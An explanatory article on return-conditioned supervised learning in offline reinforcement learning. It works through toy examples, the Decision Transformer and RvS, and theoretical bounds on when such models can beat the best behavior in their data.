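# Whether return-conditioned models can exceed the best behavior in their training data

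## How return-conditioned models are trained and used

Return-conditioned models are one of the simpler approaches to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with choosing sequences of actions to collect as much reward as possible. Designers train the model on recorded behavior to predict each action from the situation and the total reward that followed. They then run it with a high total as input, so that it outputs the kind of action that preceded high totals in the recordings. Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, gave this family of methods its usual name, return-conditioned supervised learning (RCSL). The idea dates from 2019, when two groups proposed it as Upside Down Reinforcement Learning and as Reward-Conditioned Policies.

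A return-conditioned model that cannot do better than the best behavior in its training data is of little use where that behavior is mediocre. It may also be less dangerous, since its skill would not exceed the level already recorded.

### A small example

Suppose a warehouse robot makes two moves per run. It starts at the dock and takes either the short aisle, which earns 3 points, or the long aisle, which earns 1. Both aisles lead to a crossing, where the robot turns into the left bay for 5 points or the right bay for 2, and the run ends. The dock and the crossing are *states*, the moves are *actions*, and the points are *rewards*. The log holds three runs:

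| Run | At the dock | At the crossing | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | short aisle, reward 3 | right bay, reward 2 | 5 |
| B | long aisle, reward 1 | left bay, reward 5 | 6 |
| C | long aisle, reward 1 | right bay, reward 2 | 3 |

Each row is a *trajectory*, the full sequence of states, actions and rewards, and its *return* is the sum of the rewards. The *return-to-go* at a step is the sum of the rewards from that step to the end, so run B has a return-to-go of 6 at the dock and 5 at the crossing.

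A *policy* is a rule that assigns each action a probability in each state. The *behavior policy* is the rule, or mixture of rules, that produced the log. In practice, a mixture may come from several human operators or from one controller at different stages of its training. Judging by the counts, the behavior policy here took the long aisle two times in three and the right bay two times in three.

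In *offline reinforcement learning*, the learner learns only from the log and cannot send the robot out again. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, gives the examples of a hospital that cannot randomize treatments to find the best dose and a firm that inherits ten years of transaction records and wants a better pricing rule without running new experiments.

### Training and acting

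Training begins with relabelling. For every step of every trajectory, the designer writes down the state, the return-to-go $g_t$ and the action. Run C becomes two such triples: dock, 3, long aisle; and crossing, 2, right bay. It was a poor run, but it is a perfectly good demonstration of how to score 3, and this is why RCSL can learn from bad data as well as good. The designer then fits a policy $\pi$ by maximum likelihood, adjusting the model until the recorded actions are as probable as possible given their labels. In symbols, training minimizes

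$$-\sum_{\text{trajectories}}\ \sum_{t} \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t, g_t).$$

Training a return-conditioned model is ordinary supervised learning. Brandfonbrener and colleagues write the loss using the return of the whole trajectory instead of the return-to-go. The two carry the same information if the state includes the rewards received so far.

With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the result has an exact form. Writing $\beta$ for the behavior policy and $P_\beta$ for probabilities under it, Brandfonbrener and colleagues use Bayes' rule to obtain

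$$\pi(a \mid s, g) = \beta(a \mid s)\,\frac{P_\beta(g \mid s, a)}{P_\beta(g \mid s)}.$$

RCSL therefore reweights the behavior policy, raising the probability of actions that were followed by the given return more often than average and lowering the probability of the others. At the dock, for example, the behavior policy chose the long aisle two times in three. Half of those runs returned 6, compared with one-third of all runs from the dock. For a return of 6, the formula gives the long aisle a probability of 2/3 × 1/2 ÷ 1/3 = 1, so the model always takes it. *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) states the same rule for continuous returns, using probability densities.

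An action that the behavior policy never took keeps a probability of zero. The formula's denominator is the *return coverage*, the probability, in the data, of obtaining the requested return from the current state. If that return never occurred from that state, the denominator is zero and the formula is undefined. A neural network still outputs some action in this case, but the formula does not determine which.

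To act, the user supplies a *commanded return*, which many papers call the target or desired return. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Free from Bellman Completeness*, set out the loop:

1. Give the model the current state and the commanded return, and draw an action.
2. Carry out the action and observe the reward and the next state.
3. Subtract the reward from the commanded return.
4. Repeat until the episode ends.

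With a command of 6, the robot takes the long aisle and earns 1, which lowers the command to 5. At the crossing, only run B was labeled 5, so the robot turns left and earns 5, which brings the command to 0. With a command of 3, the same model takes the long aisle and then the right bay. The command therefore selects among many policies within one trained model. The command is usually a fixed starting number minus the rewards earned so far, but *How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?* (2025) allows any function of the state and the time step to set it.

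The commanded return is an input to the model, and the model may not achieve it. In *RvS*, Emmons, Eysenbach and colleagues (2021) trained a model to control a simulated walking body on data from two controllers, one middling and one expert. On a scale where 100 is expert performance, a command of 100 produced about 70, while a command of 110 produced about 105. The achieved returns clustered at the levels of the two controllers, with none in between. Emmons and colleagues tuned the command separately for each task, which requires trial runs in the environment that a strictly offline learner cannot make.

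### The two cloning baselines

*Behavior cloning* drops the return and predicts the action from the state alone. Trained on the robot's log, it chooses the long aisle two times in three and the right bay two times in three, matching the frequencies in the log. Its average return is about 4.67, the same as the average of the three recorded runs. One time in nine, by chance, it takes the short aisle and then the left bay, and earns 8.

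*Top-percent cloning* discards the worse trajectories and clones the rest. Chen, Lu and colleagues introduced it in *Decision Transformer* (2021) as a check on their own method. They ranked the data by episode return and cloned the top 10, 25 or 40 percent. Keeping the top third of the robot's log leaves run B, so the clone earns 6 every time.

Top-percent cloning is the natural control for any claim about return conditioning. If a model given a high return command does no better than a clone of the best trajectories, the return input may only have filtered the data. Cloning yields a single policy, however, while RCSL accepts a new command at any time. RCSL also trains on the low-return trajectories, and Brandfonbrener and colleagues point out that these can still carry information about how to interact with the environment. The best cut-off for cloning is also unknown in advance. Chen and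 colleagues note that finding it takes trial runs, so they did not regard their baseline as a realistic method.

### One Bellman backup

Most offline reinforcement learning works differently. *Value-based learning* estimates, for each state and action, the return to expect after taking that action and choosing well from then on. The usual symbol for this estimate is $Q(s,a)$. The learner computes it backwards, from later steps to earlier ones, with an update that researchers call the Bellman backup:

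$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow r(s,a) + \mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[\max_{a'} Q(s',a')\Big].$$

Here $r(s,a)$ is the immediate reward, $s'$ is the next state and $\mathbb{E}_{s'}$ averages over the possible next states. Repeating such updates across a problem is a form of dynamic programming.

One backup is enough for the robot's log. At the crossing the run is about to end, so the values are just the rewards: 5 for the left bay and 2 for the right. Backing these up to the dock gives 3 + max(5, 2) = 8 for the short aisle and 1 + 5 = 6 for the long aisle. A policy that picks the action with the highest value at each step takes the short aisle, turns left and earns 8, although no run in the log earned more than 6.

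RCSL training gives the short aisle the label 5 because a right turn happened to follow it in run A. The gain comes from the maximum in the backup, which uses the best known action from the crossing regardless of what followed in run A. That action appears only in run B. Combining parts of different trajectories in this way is called *trajectory stitching*.

Taking the maximum also causes errors when value-based methods learn from fixed data. Suppose the crossing had a third exit that no run ever took, and a neural network wrongly assigned it a value of 9. The backup would then value the short aisle at 12, and the policy would head for the untested exit. A learner that could still act would soon try the exit and discover the mistake, but an offline learner cannot. Rawat describes how such errors compound as the backup carries them to earlier steps. The standard remedy is pessimism, which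 lowers the value estimates for actions with little support in the data. Conservative Q-learning (CQL), the main value-based competitor in the Decision Transformer paper, uses this approach.

Zhou and colleagues also stress that when a network replaces a table of values, the guarantees for these methods require *Bellman completeness*. This means that applying a backup to any function the network can represent must give another function it can represent. Enlarging the network does not ensure this. RCSL has no such requirement because it never performs a backup. Much of its appeal is that training without backups is stable and comparatively easy to debug.

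### The Decision Transformer and RvS

The best-known version of RCSL is the Decision Transformer of Chen and colleagues, which uses the transformer, the neural network architecture behind large language models. It predicts the next action from the last $K$ time steps. Each step contributes one token each for the return-to-go, the state and the action, so the network receives $3K$ tokens. Chen and colleagues set $K$ to 30 for most of their Atari games, 50 for Pong, and 20 for most simulated bodies. Training and acting otherwise follow the procedure above. In Brandfonbrener and colleagues' terms, the design is RCSL with the history counted as part of the state.

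In 2021 experiments on four Atari games, Chen and colleagues found that the transformer scored much higher when it could see a history of earlier steps. Cutting the window to one step lowered the score from 267.5 to 73.9 on Breakout and from 106.1 to 2.5 on Pong, on a scale where 100 is a professional player's score. They conjecture that the history lets the transformer identify which of the many policies in the data produced the current run.

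RvS, published later the same year, replaced the transformer with a plain feedforward network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units. The network takes only the current state and a target, with no history. In the return-conditioned form, the target is the average reward over the remaining steps rather than the total; a second form takes a goal, such as a location to reach. On simulated locomotion, the return-conditioned form averaged 54.7, compared with 57.0 for the Decision Transformer. Reaching that score required careful choices of network size and, on certain tasks, regularization (measures against overfitting). Emmons and colleagues suspect that earlier negative reports about simple networks came from neglecting these choices.

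The two results are compatible, since Emmons and colleagues did not test Atari. The designs also performed similarly in Rawat's 2026 simulation of a retailer pricing perishable stock, where RvS reached 97.0 percent of the optimal return and a simplified Decision Transformer reached 96.3 percent. However, the retailer's recorded prices were already close to optimal, and plain behavior cloning reached 96.8 percent, so the simulation could hardly have revealed a difference between the designs.

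### The D4RL benchmark

Much of the experimental evidence on return conditioning comes from D4RL, a collection of fixed datasets that Justin Fu and colleagues released in 2020. Three groups of tasks appear often in the literature.

The locomotion tasks use simulated bodies named HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker, each with several datasets. The *medium* dataset contains a million time steps from a controller that gets about a third of an expert's score. *Medium-replay* contains everything an agent experienced while training up to that level, and *medium-expert* combines a million medium steps with a million expert steps. There is also a *random* dataset. In Franka Kitchen, a robot arm has to complete several chores in order, such as opening a microwave and then flipping a switch, and the data are human demonstrations. One of its datasets, *mixed*, never shows the full sequence. AntMaze places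 a four-legged robot in a maze and rewards it only for reaching the goal. It was built for D4RL to test whether a method can combine pieces of different trajectories.

Scores follow a common scale:

$$100 \times \frac{\text{return} - \text{random return}}{\text{expert return} - \text{random return}}.$$

A score of 0 matches random actions and a score of 100 matches an expert policy, whichever dataset the model trained on. A score of 60 after training on medium data is therefore well below expert level and well above the typical run in the dataset, but it is not enough to tell whether the model beat the best run.

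## What it means to do better than the data

A dataset contains several levels of performance, so a model can do better than its data in several senses. Five standards matter for return-conditioned models:

- **Average recorded return:** what the recorded runs earned on average.
- **Best contributing policy:** the average return of the best single person or program that supplied runs.
- **Best recorded trajectory:** the highest return of any one run.
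- **Best stitched policy:** the best policy that uses only state-action pairs present in the data.
- **True optimum:** the best policy of all, which may need actions that nobody recorded.

In a deterministic problem, each standard is at least as high as the one listed before it. When chance affects the rewards, the best recorded trajectory can be a misleading standard because its high return may be due to luck.

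### The standards in one example

Consider a deterministic problem with four states, S, T, M and N, and a log of three runs:

| Start | First move | Second move | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | to M, reward 4 | bad action, reward 0 | 4 |
| S | to N, reward 1 | recorded action, reward 5 | 6 |
| T | to M, reward 0 | good action, reward 10 | 10 |

There is also an action at M that nobody tried, and it pays 20.

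The recorded trajectories from S earn 5 on average and 6 at best. The best stitched policy earns 14 by moving from S to M for 4 points and then taking the good action recorded in the run from T. The optimal policy also moves to M but takes the untried action there, and earns 24.

The best contributing policy depends on who produced the runs. If one operator made both runs from S by tossing a coin, the operator's average return is 5. If two operators with fixed habits made one run each, the better operator's return is 6.

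These figures are all for runs that start at S. The highest return in the whole log is 10, but that run began at T, so it doesn't indicate what a policy can earn from S.

| Standard | Return from S | Operation |
|---|---|---|
| Average recorded return | 5 | Filtering exceeds it |
| Best contributing policy | 5 or 6 | Averaging out errors can exceed it |
| Best recorded trajectory | 6 | Filtering reaches it |
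| Best stitched policy | 14 | Stitching reaches it |
| True optimum | 24 | New experience reaches it; extrapolation sometimes does |

Filtering means keeping the better runs and imitating them. Top-percent cloning does this explicitly, and RCSL with a command of 6 has the same effect here, since both go to N and earn 6. Filtering alone cannot earn more than 6 because it selects among whole runs.

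Plain behavior cloning beats the best recorded trajectory in this example. The clone goes to M half the time, and at M it takes the good action half the time. Its average return from S is ½ × 9 + ½ × 6 = 7.5. One time in four, it follows the stitched path by chance and earns 14. A score above the best recorded run is thus weak evidence that the return input helped, unless a clone without that input scores lower.

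### A command of 14

Suppose the user suspects that a return of 14 is possible from S and commands it. In the training data, the move from S to M is labeled 4 and the move to N is labeled 6. No recorded run from S returned 14, so the return coverage is zero, and the choice depends on how the network extends the pattern it has learned. The higher label went with N, so a network that continues the trend will also go to N. It earns 1 point there, which reduces the command to 13, but the only label for that state in the training data is 5. The network finishes with a return of 6.

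If the network happens to go to M instead, it earns 4 and the command falls to 10. The labels at M are 0 for the bad action and 10 for the good one. The command is now inside the data, so the model takes the good action and achieves the full 14. Only the first decision required it to go beyond its training. (This applies to a model that sees just the state and the command. A Decision Transformer also sees the history, and it has never seen a run that came from S and still had 10 points to collect.)

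No command from the recorded labels at S produces this result. A command of 6 leads to N, and a command of 4 leads to M but leaves a command of 0 there, which selects the bad action. *How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?* proposes resetting the command in each state to the highest return recorded from there. This would help at M, where the command would become 10, but the highest label at S is still 6, so the model would go to N instead of M. Confusingly, the paper calls the resulting policy the "optimal stitched policy". It calls the policy that earns 14 the "optimal in-distribution policy", and reaching that policy requires an extended version of the method that looks several steps ahead.

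Other descriptions of return conditioning also conflate the standards. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Mobility Robustness Optimization* (2025), which applies a Decision Transformer to mobile networks, says the method joins parts of suboptimal trajectories into an optimal one. In the example, though, even perfect stitching earns 14, while the optimum is 24. *How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?* describes the limit of RCSL first as a failure to outperform the behavior policy and then as a failure to outperform the best recorded trajectory. The first description is too strong, since RCSL did outperform the behavior policy on the warehouse robot's log. The paper's own illustration supports the second description. Its three recorded runs return 80, 81 and 75, and the best command is 81, although a combination of the runs' actions would earn more.

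### Actions that nobody recorded

Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018) formalize the best stitched policy in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*. They treat the log as its own environment, in which each action leads to the next states as often as it did in the recordings. They prove that Q-learning, the standard value-based method, converges to the optimal values for this environment when it learns from the log alone. They also prove that in a deterministic problem, their *batch-constrained* version, which may choose only recorded actions, matches or outperforms the behavior policy from every state in the data. In the example, this version would earn 14 from S and 10 from T.

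Without that restriction, a wrong guess at the value of the untried action at M could mislead the learner, as with the warehouse robot's untested exit. In 2018, Fujimoto and colleagues trained an unrestricted learner on three kinds of dataset from the simulated Hopper body. It always did much worse than the controller that had supplied the data, even when both learned from identical data at the same time. A learner that tries for the true optimum can therefore earn less than the average recorded return.

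In newer work, *Adjusting the Output of Decision Transformer with Action Gradient* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a setting in which a learner can successfully go beyond the recorded actions. The problem has a single state, an action is a number $a$, and the reward is $1 - a^2$. The data contain only actions with $|a| > 0.5$, so every recorded reward is below 0.75, while the optimum is 1, at $a = 0$. The Decision Transformer did not find the missing actions, and predicting a better command for it did not solve the problem. Lin and colleagues then trained a second network, a *critic*, to estimate the reward of each action. Moving the chosen action in the direction that raised the critic's estimate led to actions in the gap between $-0.5$ and $0.5$.

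That problem is about as favorable to extrapolation as a problem can be, because the reward is a smooth curve and the data on both sides of the gap point towards the peak. Lin and colleagues argue that most practical reward functions are also smooth. But the untried action at M has no such neighbors, and the log would look the same if its reward were 2 instead of 20, so the only way to learn the reward is to try the action.

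### Beating every contributor without stitching

A model can also outperform everyone who supplied its data by averaging out their errors. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, studied this effect in models that imitate a group of experts and receive no information about rewards. In their terms, a model $\hat f$ *transcends* the experts $f_1, \dots, f_k$ if its average reward is higher than that of the best one:

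$$R(\hat f) > \max_i R(f_i).$$

This is the standard of the best contributing policy. Exact imitation cannot meet it if each expert is equally likely to answer every question. The model then reproduces the average of the experts' answer distributions, so it earns the average of their rewards, which is never more than the highest:

$$R(\hat f) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} R(f_i) \le \max_i R(f_i).$$

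The result changes if the model samples at a low *temperature*, a setting that controls how strongly it favors its most probable answer. At temperature 1 it draws answers in proportion to their learned probabilities, and near 0 it almost always gives the most probable one. Zhang and colleagues show that sampling at a low temperature amounts to a majority vote among the experts. Suppose one expert is correct 40 percent of the time and otherwise errs to the left, while another is correct 40 percent of the time and otherwise errs to the right. Their average puts 40 percent on the correct answer and 30 percent on each error, so near temperature 0 the model almost always answers correctly.

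To test this, Zhang and colleagues trained chess models on human games from lichess.org, with a cap on the players' ratings. The models had 50 million parameters and learned to predict the text of game transcripts, which contained moves and final results but not player ratings or board positions. Each model then played 100 games against each of three levels of the Stockfish chess engine. At a temperature of 0.001, the models capped at 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500.

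The model capped at 1500 did not exceed its cap. Zhang and colleagues suggest that its training games were not diverse enough. A player rated 1000 may resemble a player rated 1500 who makes random mistakes, and a vote removes them. The weaknesses of a player rated 1500 may be more consistent, so a vote would preserve them. They also found that players' choices in common positions varied less as the cap rose, which is consistent with this explanation. However, the measure leaves out most middle-game positions, which occur only once in the data, and three models are too few to establish a cause.

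The improvement came mostly from a few positions. For the model capped at 1000, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the estimated chance of winning by 2.15 percentage points on average, and by more than 5 points in some positions. We would expect this pattern if the vote removes occasional blunders. Zhang and colleagues say their results are not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond a human expert's ability. The experiment also doesn't show whether the models played better than the best individual games in their data, because a rating summarizes performance over many games.

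Voting also hurts performance when the majority is wrong. On the warehouse robot's log, a clone at temperature 0 would make the most common choice at each step and earn 3, the lowest return in the log.

In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) extended this work to contributors with different areas of knowledge. They invented a network of facts about fictional entities, generated text from simulated experts who each knew part of it, and trained language models on the text. When the experts' errors were independent, voting allowed a model trained on 100 experts, who each knew only 20 percent of the facts, to answer over 80 percent of the questions correctly. At temperature 1, the model's accuracy stayed close to that of a single expert.

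A model can also beat each contributor without a vote, if the contributors supply more data on the subjects they know. Abreu and colleagues call this *skill selection*. For two experts $a$ and $b$, they prove that it requires

$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[(r_x(a) - r_x(b))\,(g(a \mid x) - g(b \mid x))\big] > 0,$$

where $r_x$ is an expert's reward on question $x$ and $g$ is the share of the data on that question that comes from the expert. In words, the better expert on a question must tend to be the one who writes about it more. With enough such specialists, the models came close to perfect accuracy even when each expert knew 1 percent of the facts.

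Return conditioning works similarly, since a high command gives more weight to contributors whose runs ended well. But it weights them by the outcome of the run, not by their skill at each step. In the S–M–N–T example, the contributor who took the good action at M has no recorded run from S, so a command given at S cannot favor that contributor's choices.

Combining knowledge from two experts was much harder for the models. Abreu and colleagues asked questions that needed one fact from each expert, linked through a shared entity, much as the stitched path links two runs through M. The model answered 34 percent correctly, compared with 20 percent for a simple statistical shortcut. Accuracy rose above 60 percent when the model wrote out the linking entity first, which turned the question into two lookups.

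### A hard case: routing heuristics

Whether a model does better than its data depends heavily on the choice of standard, as a study of the traveling salesman problem shows. The task is to find the shortest tour that visits every point on a map once and returns to the start. *Offline Decision Transformers for Neural Combinatorial Optimization* (Ohigashi and Hamada, 2026) reports that a Decision Transformer consistently produces better tours than the four classical heuristics it learned from. The nearest neighbor heuristic always moves to the closest unvisited point. Nearest insertion and farthest insertion build a loop by adding one point at a time, and simulated annealing improves a tour through random changes.

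Ohigashi and Hamada did not train one model on all four sets of tours. They trained a separate model for each heuristic and each map size, on a million maps, and tested it on 10,000 new ones. They also trained a clone with the same network, by fixing the return input at 0 throughout. Each cell below gives the average excess over the shortest possible tour, in percent, for the heuristic, the clone and the return-conditioned model, in that order:

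| Training tours | 20 points | 50 points | 100 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbor | 17.24 / 17.28 / 16.73 | 22.73 / 22.74 / 22.60 | 24.81 / 24.75 / 24.76 |
| Nearest insertion | 13.24 / 12.26 / 6.43 | 19.12 / 18.20 / 14.98 | 21.77 / 22.00 / 19.84 |
| Farthest insertion | 2.36 / 1.85 / 1.30 | 5.62 / 3.70 / 3.14 | 7.62 / 5.22 / 4.73 |
| Simulated annealing | 1.51 / 0.98 / 0.83 | 4.41 / 2.93 / 2.39 | 12.36 / 10.31 / 6.07 |

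Every return-conditioned model has a lower average excess than the heuristic that generated its training data, although the margin for nearest neighbor is tiny. The models trained on farthest insertion and simulated annealing also beat the averages of all four heuristics at every size. The other two models do not come close to the stronger heuristics. No model reaches the optimum on average.

These are averages over all the test maps. A user could run all four heuristics on each map and keep the shortest tour, which would do at least as well on average as the best single heuristic, and better if different heuristics give the shortest tour on different maps. Because each map is a separate starting point, this shortest tour is the closest equivalent to the best recorded trajectory. Ohigashi and Hamada do not report how the models compare with it, so their results do not show that any model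 beats the best of the four heuristics on each map.

The heuristics' standard deviations allow a rough estimate of how the models compare with the best heuristic tour on each map. If the excess lengths for farthest insertion and simulated annealing are independent and roughly normal, keeping the shorter of those two tours would give an average excess of about 3.2 percent at 50 points and 7.3 percent at 100 points. The two weaker heuristics would rarely produce a shorter one. The best models average 2.39 and 4.73 percent, so they would probably still produce shorter tours on average, though not necessarily on every map. At 20 points the values cluster too close to zero for this calculation, and the model's lead over simulated annealing alone is only 0.68 percentage points.

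*Dynamic Multi-Depot Vehicle Routing with Online Requests* (2026) compares learned policies with simple rules on 20 shared scenarios of a related problem. A rule that chooses the nearest feasible option had the lowest average cost and was the best method in 18 of the 20 scenarios. The learned policies were not return-conditioned, but the same count of how often each method was best, which is missing for the traveling salesman models, would settle the question for them.

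Ohigashi and Hamada suggest that the large gains on simulated annealing come from stitching, because its random search produces varied tours with good segments to combine. But much of the gain seems to come simply from averaging out random errors, because the clone achieves about three-quarters of the improvement at 20 and 50 points without using returns. At 100 points it achieves about a third. The return input accounts for the rest, but that part could come from filtering as well as stitching, and the study has no top-percent clone to separate the two. Neither the clone nor the return-conditioned model improved much on nearest neighbor, which fits the averaging explanation because nearest neighbor follows one fixed rule and has no random errors to remove.

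## When asking for a high return yields the best policy

Commanding the best possible return produces the best policy when the results of actions are predictable and the behavior policy already achieves that return some of the time. Brandfonbrener and colleagues proved this in 2022 for the policy that an ideal model would learn.

### What an ideal model computes

An ideal model follows the Bayes formula introduced with the warehouse robot:

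$$\pi(a \mid s, g) = \beta(a \mid s)\,\frac{P_\beta(g \mid s, a)}{P_\beta(g \mid s)}.$$

Multiplying $\beta(a \mid s)$ by $P_\beta(g \mid s, a)$ gives the probability that the action and the return occur together. Dividing that product by $P_\beta(g \mid s)$ gives the action's share of the runs that earned that return. The behavior policy also made every later choice in those runs, so a good action gets little credit if poor choices usually followed it.

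The formula also limits how much a command can change the policy. Since $P_\beta(g \mid s, a)$ is at most 1, an action's probability can grow by a factor of at most $1/P_\beta(g \mid s)$. If half of the runs from a state achieved the commanded return, no action's probability there can more than double. The formula gives zero probability to actions the behavior policy never takes in a state, and it is undefined for returns the behavior policy never achieves from that state.

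These limits depend on what the behavior policy can do, which may be more than a short log shows. None of the warehouse robot's three runs earned 8. But suppose the behavior policy takes the short aisle one time in three and, independently, turns left one time in three, so that it earns 8 in one run out of nine. A model trained on a long log from this policy and given a command of 8 takes the short aisle with probability 1/3 × 1/3 ÷ 1/9 = 1. The robot earns 3 there, the command falls to 5, and the robot turns left to earn the rest. The model earns 8 every time, while the behavior policy averages about 4.67.

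Forty runs would bring the chance of missing an 8 below 1 percent. But if the operator who takes the short aisle always turns right, a log of any length will contain no 8.

The amount of improvement depends on how much the actions differ. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, derives an exact formula for tasks that end in success or failure, where a command of 1 means "succeed". At each state, consider drawing one action from the conditioned policy and then going back to the behavior policy. The relative gain in the success rate is

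$$\frac{\text{variance of the success rate across actions}}{(\text{average success rate})^2},$$

with each action weighted by how often the behavior policy takes it. If an 8 counts as success for the robot, the success rate is 1/3 after the short aisle and 0 after the long one, with an average of 1/9. The formula gives a gain of 2, or 200 percent, and taking the short aisle does triple the chance of success from 1/9 to 1/3.

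Russo also proves that exact conditioning on success never lowers the success rate, even when chance affects the results, but the improvement may be tiny. If two equally common actions succeed 49.5 and 50.5 percent of the time, conditioning raises the success rate from 50 to 50.005 percent, while always choosing the better action would raise it to 50.5 percent.

### The guarantee for near-deterministic problems

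The theorem of Brandfonbrener and colleagues makes a stronger claim under stricter conditions. It covers problems with $H$ steps and rewards between 0 and 1, so a return can be at most $H$. Let $f(s)$ be the command in state $s$, $\pi_f$ the ideal model's policy under that command, and $J(\pi_f)$ the average return it achieves. The theorem has three assumptions:

- **Return coverage:** from every starting state $s_1$, the behavior policy achieves the commanded return $f(s_1)$ with probability at least $\alpha$.
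- **Near-determinism:** each action in each state has one predictable reward and next state, and the actual result differs from it with probability at most $\epsilon$. The starting state may still be random.
- **Consistent command:** the command falls by exactly the reward received at each step.

Under these assumptions,

$$\mathbb{E}[f(s_1)] - J(\pi_f) \le \epsilon\left(\frac{1}{\alpha} + 2\right)H^2.$$

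The left side is the average shortfall, the difference between the return the user asked for and the return the model earned. When $\epsilon = 0$, the shortfall cannot be positive, however rare the requested return was. The $1/\alpha$ appears because a rare return is harder to reproduce when the environment is partly random, since accidents may account for a larger share of the few runs that achieved it. One factor of $H$ reflects the number of steps at which something can go wrong, and the other reflects the most return that a single accident can lose.

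Suppose a task has 20 steps and one action in a thousand has an unexpected result. If 10 percent of runs achieved the commanded return, the bound on the shortfall is 0.001 × 12 × 400 = 4.8 points out of 20. If only 1 percent did, the bound is 40.8 points, which exceeds the 20-point maximum and so guarantees nothing. The bound describes the worst case, so the actual shortfall may be much smaller.

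### Why the guarantee holds

The proof is simplest when chance plays no part. The probability that the model produces a particular sequence of actions is a product of Bayes formulas, one for each step:

$$\prod_{t=1}^{H} \beta(a_t \mid s_t)\,\frac{P_\beta(f(s_t) \mid s_t, a_t)}{P_\beta(f(s_t) \mid s_t)}.$$

After action $a_t$, the reward and next state are certain, and the command falls by exactly that reward. Earning $f(s_t)$ from this point is therefore the same event as earning $f(s_{t+1})$ from the next state. The numerator at each step equals the denominator at the following step, and they cancel. What remains is

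$$\frac{\mathbf{1}[\text{return} = f(s_1)]}{P_\beta(f(s_1) \mid s_1)}\ \prod_{t=1}^{H} \beta(a_t \mid s_t),$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise.

The remaining product is the probability that the behavior policy would choose the same sequence of actions. The indicator removes every sequence that earns a different return, and the denominator rescales the rest so that their probabilities sum to 1. The model therefore earns the commanded return every time, reproducing the runs that earned it in the same proportions as the behavior policy. Because of the cancellation, the theorem requires coverage only at the start.

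When $\epsilon$ is above zero, the terms cancel only approximately. Each step adds at most $\epsilon(1/\alpha + 1)$ to the probability of missing the command, and a miss lowers the return by at most $H$ points, so $H$ steps contribute at most $\epsilon(1/\alpha + 1)H^2$. The actual run may also depart from the predicted one, with probability at most $\epsilon H$. This again lowers the return by at most $H$ points, which adds at most $\epsilon H^2$ and completes the bound.

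### What the guarantee means for beating the data

In a deterministic environment, the ideal model is therefore optimal if the user commands the highest return that any policy can earn from each starting state and the behavior policy has some chance of earning that return. If the environment is slightly random, a suitable command still gives a policy within $\epsilon(1/\alpha + 3)H^2$ of the optimum.

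Under the theorem's conditions, the model can do far better than the average run by reliably repeating a rare success, but the same proof shows that it cannot do better than the best run the behavior policy produces. In a deterministic environment, the model earns exactly its command, and a covered command is a return that some run of the behavior policy earns from the same start. *How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?* uses this reasoning to explain why standard RCSL cannot beat the best recorded trajectory. The command starts at a recorded return and falls by the rewards received, so it can only aim for totals that are already in the data.

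The user also has to know what return to ask for. Asking for less than the best possible return gives a worse policy even when the data contain something better, and asking for too much means asking for a return that the training data don't cover. If the best possible return varies with the starting state, no single target return is right for every starting state.

When rewards are continuous, the theorem must be modified because any exact return usually has probability zero, which would make $\alpha$ zero. *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* uses probability densities instead and allows rewards to deviate slightly from their predicted values. Under further assumptions about the trained model, it shows that the gap between the commanded and achieved returns consists of a small bias and a random error that shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ trajectories.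 In the paper's experiments, trained models often missed their targets, by amounts that varied with the task. The paper proposes adjusting the command through cautious trials in the real environment.

### Learning from a finite log

An actual model has to estimate action frequencies from $N$ trajectories, and coverage matters here even when the environment is fully deterministic. Brandfonbrener and colleagues bound the return that a trained model loses relative to the ideal one by

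$$\frac{C}{\alpha}\,H^2\sqrt{2L}.$$

$L$ measures the model's average prediction error over the states and returns that the behavior policy produces. $C$ limits how much more often the ideal policy visits a state than the behavior policy does. This bound requires coverage of at least $\alpha$ in every state, not only at the start.

The division by $\alpha$ comes from the averaging. A return that occurs in 1 percent of runs gets about 1 percent of the weight in the average error, so a model can have a low average error and still be very inaccurate for that return. A user who asks for a high return relies on the predictions that the model learned from the least data.

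For a fixed, finite set of candidate policies that includes the ideal one, the bound shrinks in proportion to $N^{-1/4}$, so halving it takes 16 times as much data. *How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?* reaches the same rate for its own method. The paper attributes this rate to a limitation of the analysis, since other results in offline reinforcement learning commonly achieve $N^{-1/2}$.

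A better rate would not help if the right return almost never occurs. Brandfonbrener and colleagues construct a deterministic problem to illustrate this. After a good first move, one action earns 1 point each time the agent repeats it. After a bad first move, the equivalent action earns half a point. Unfortunately, the behavior policy is much more likely to keep scoring after the bad move. For whole-number returns $k$ below $H/2$, the paper gives these probabilities:

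$$\text{good move: } 0.5 \times 0.1^k, \qquad \text{bad move: } 0.5 \times 0.25^k.$$

The bad move is therefore $2.5^k$ times as likely as the good one among runs that return $k$. With a horizon of 20, a command of 5 favors the bad move by about 98 to 1, and a command of 9 favors it by about 3,800 to 1. Asking for a higher return makes the first decision worse.

Only a command above 10 reverses this, because the bad move cannot earn more than 10 points in 20 steps. But the behavior policy achieves such a return at most about once in $10^{10}$ runs, which would take more than 300 years to collect at one run per second. The 1-point action itself, though, occurs in about one run in twenty, so a value-based learner, which learns from individual steps, could quickly discover its value.

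Return conditioning has difficulty with this problem because it sums the rewards before learning from them. If the log did not contain the separate rewards, every other method would have a similar difficulty. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) shows this with a problem resembling a combination lock. Each of $H$ steps has one correct action out of two, and the log records only whether every action was correct. A random behavior policy tries each action half the time, but with 20 steps it opens the lock about once in a million runs. The paper proves that the amount of data needed grows exponentially with $H$.

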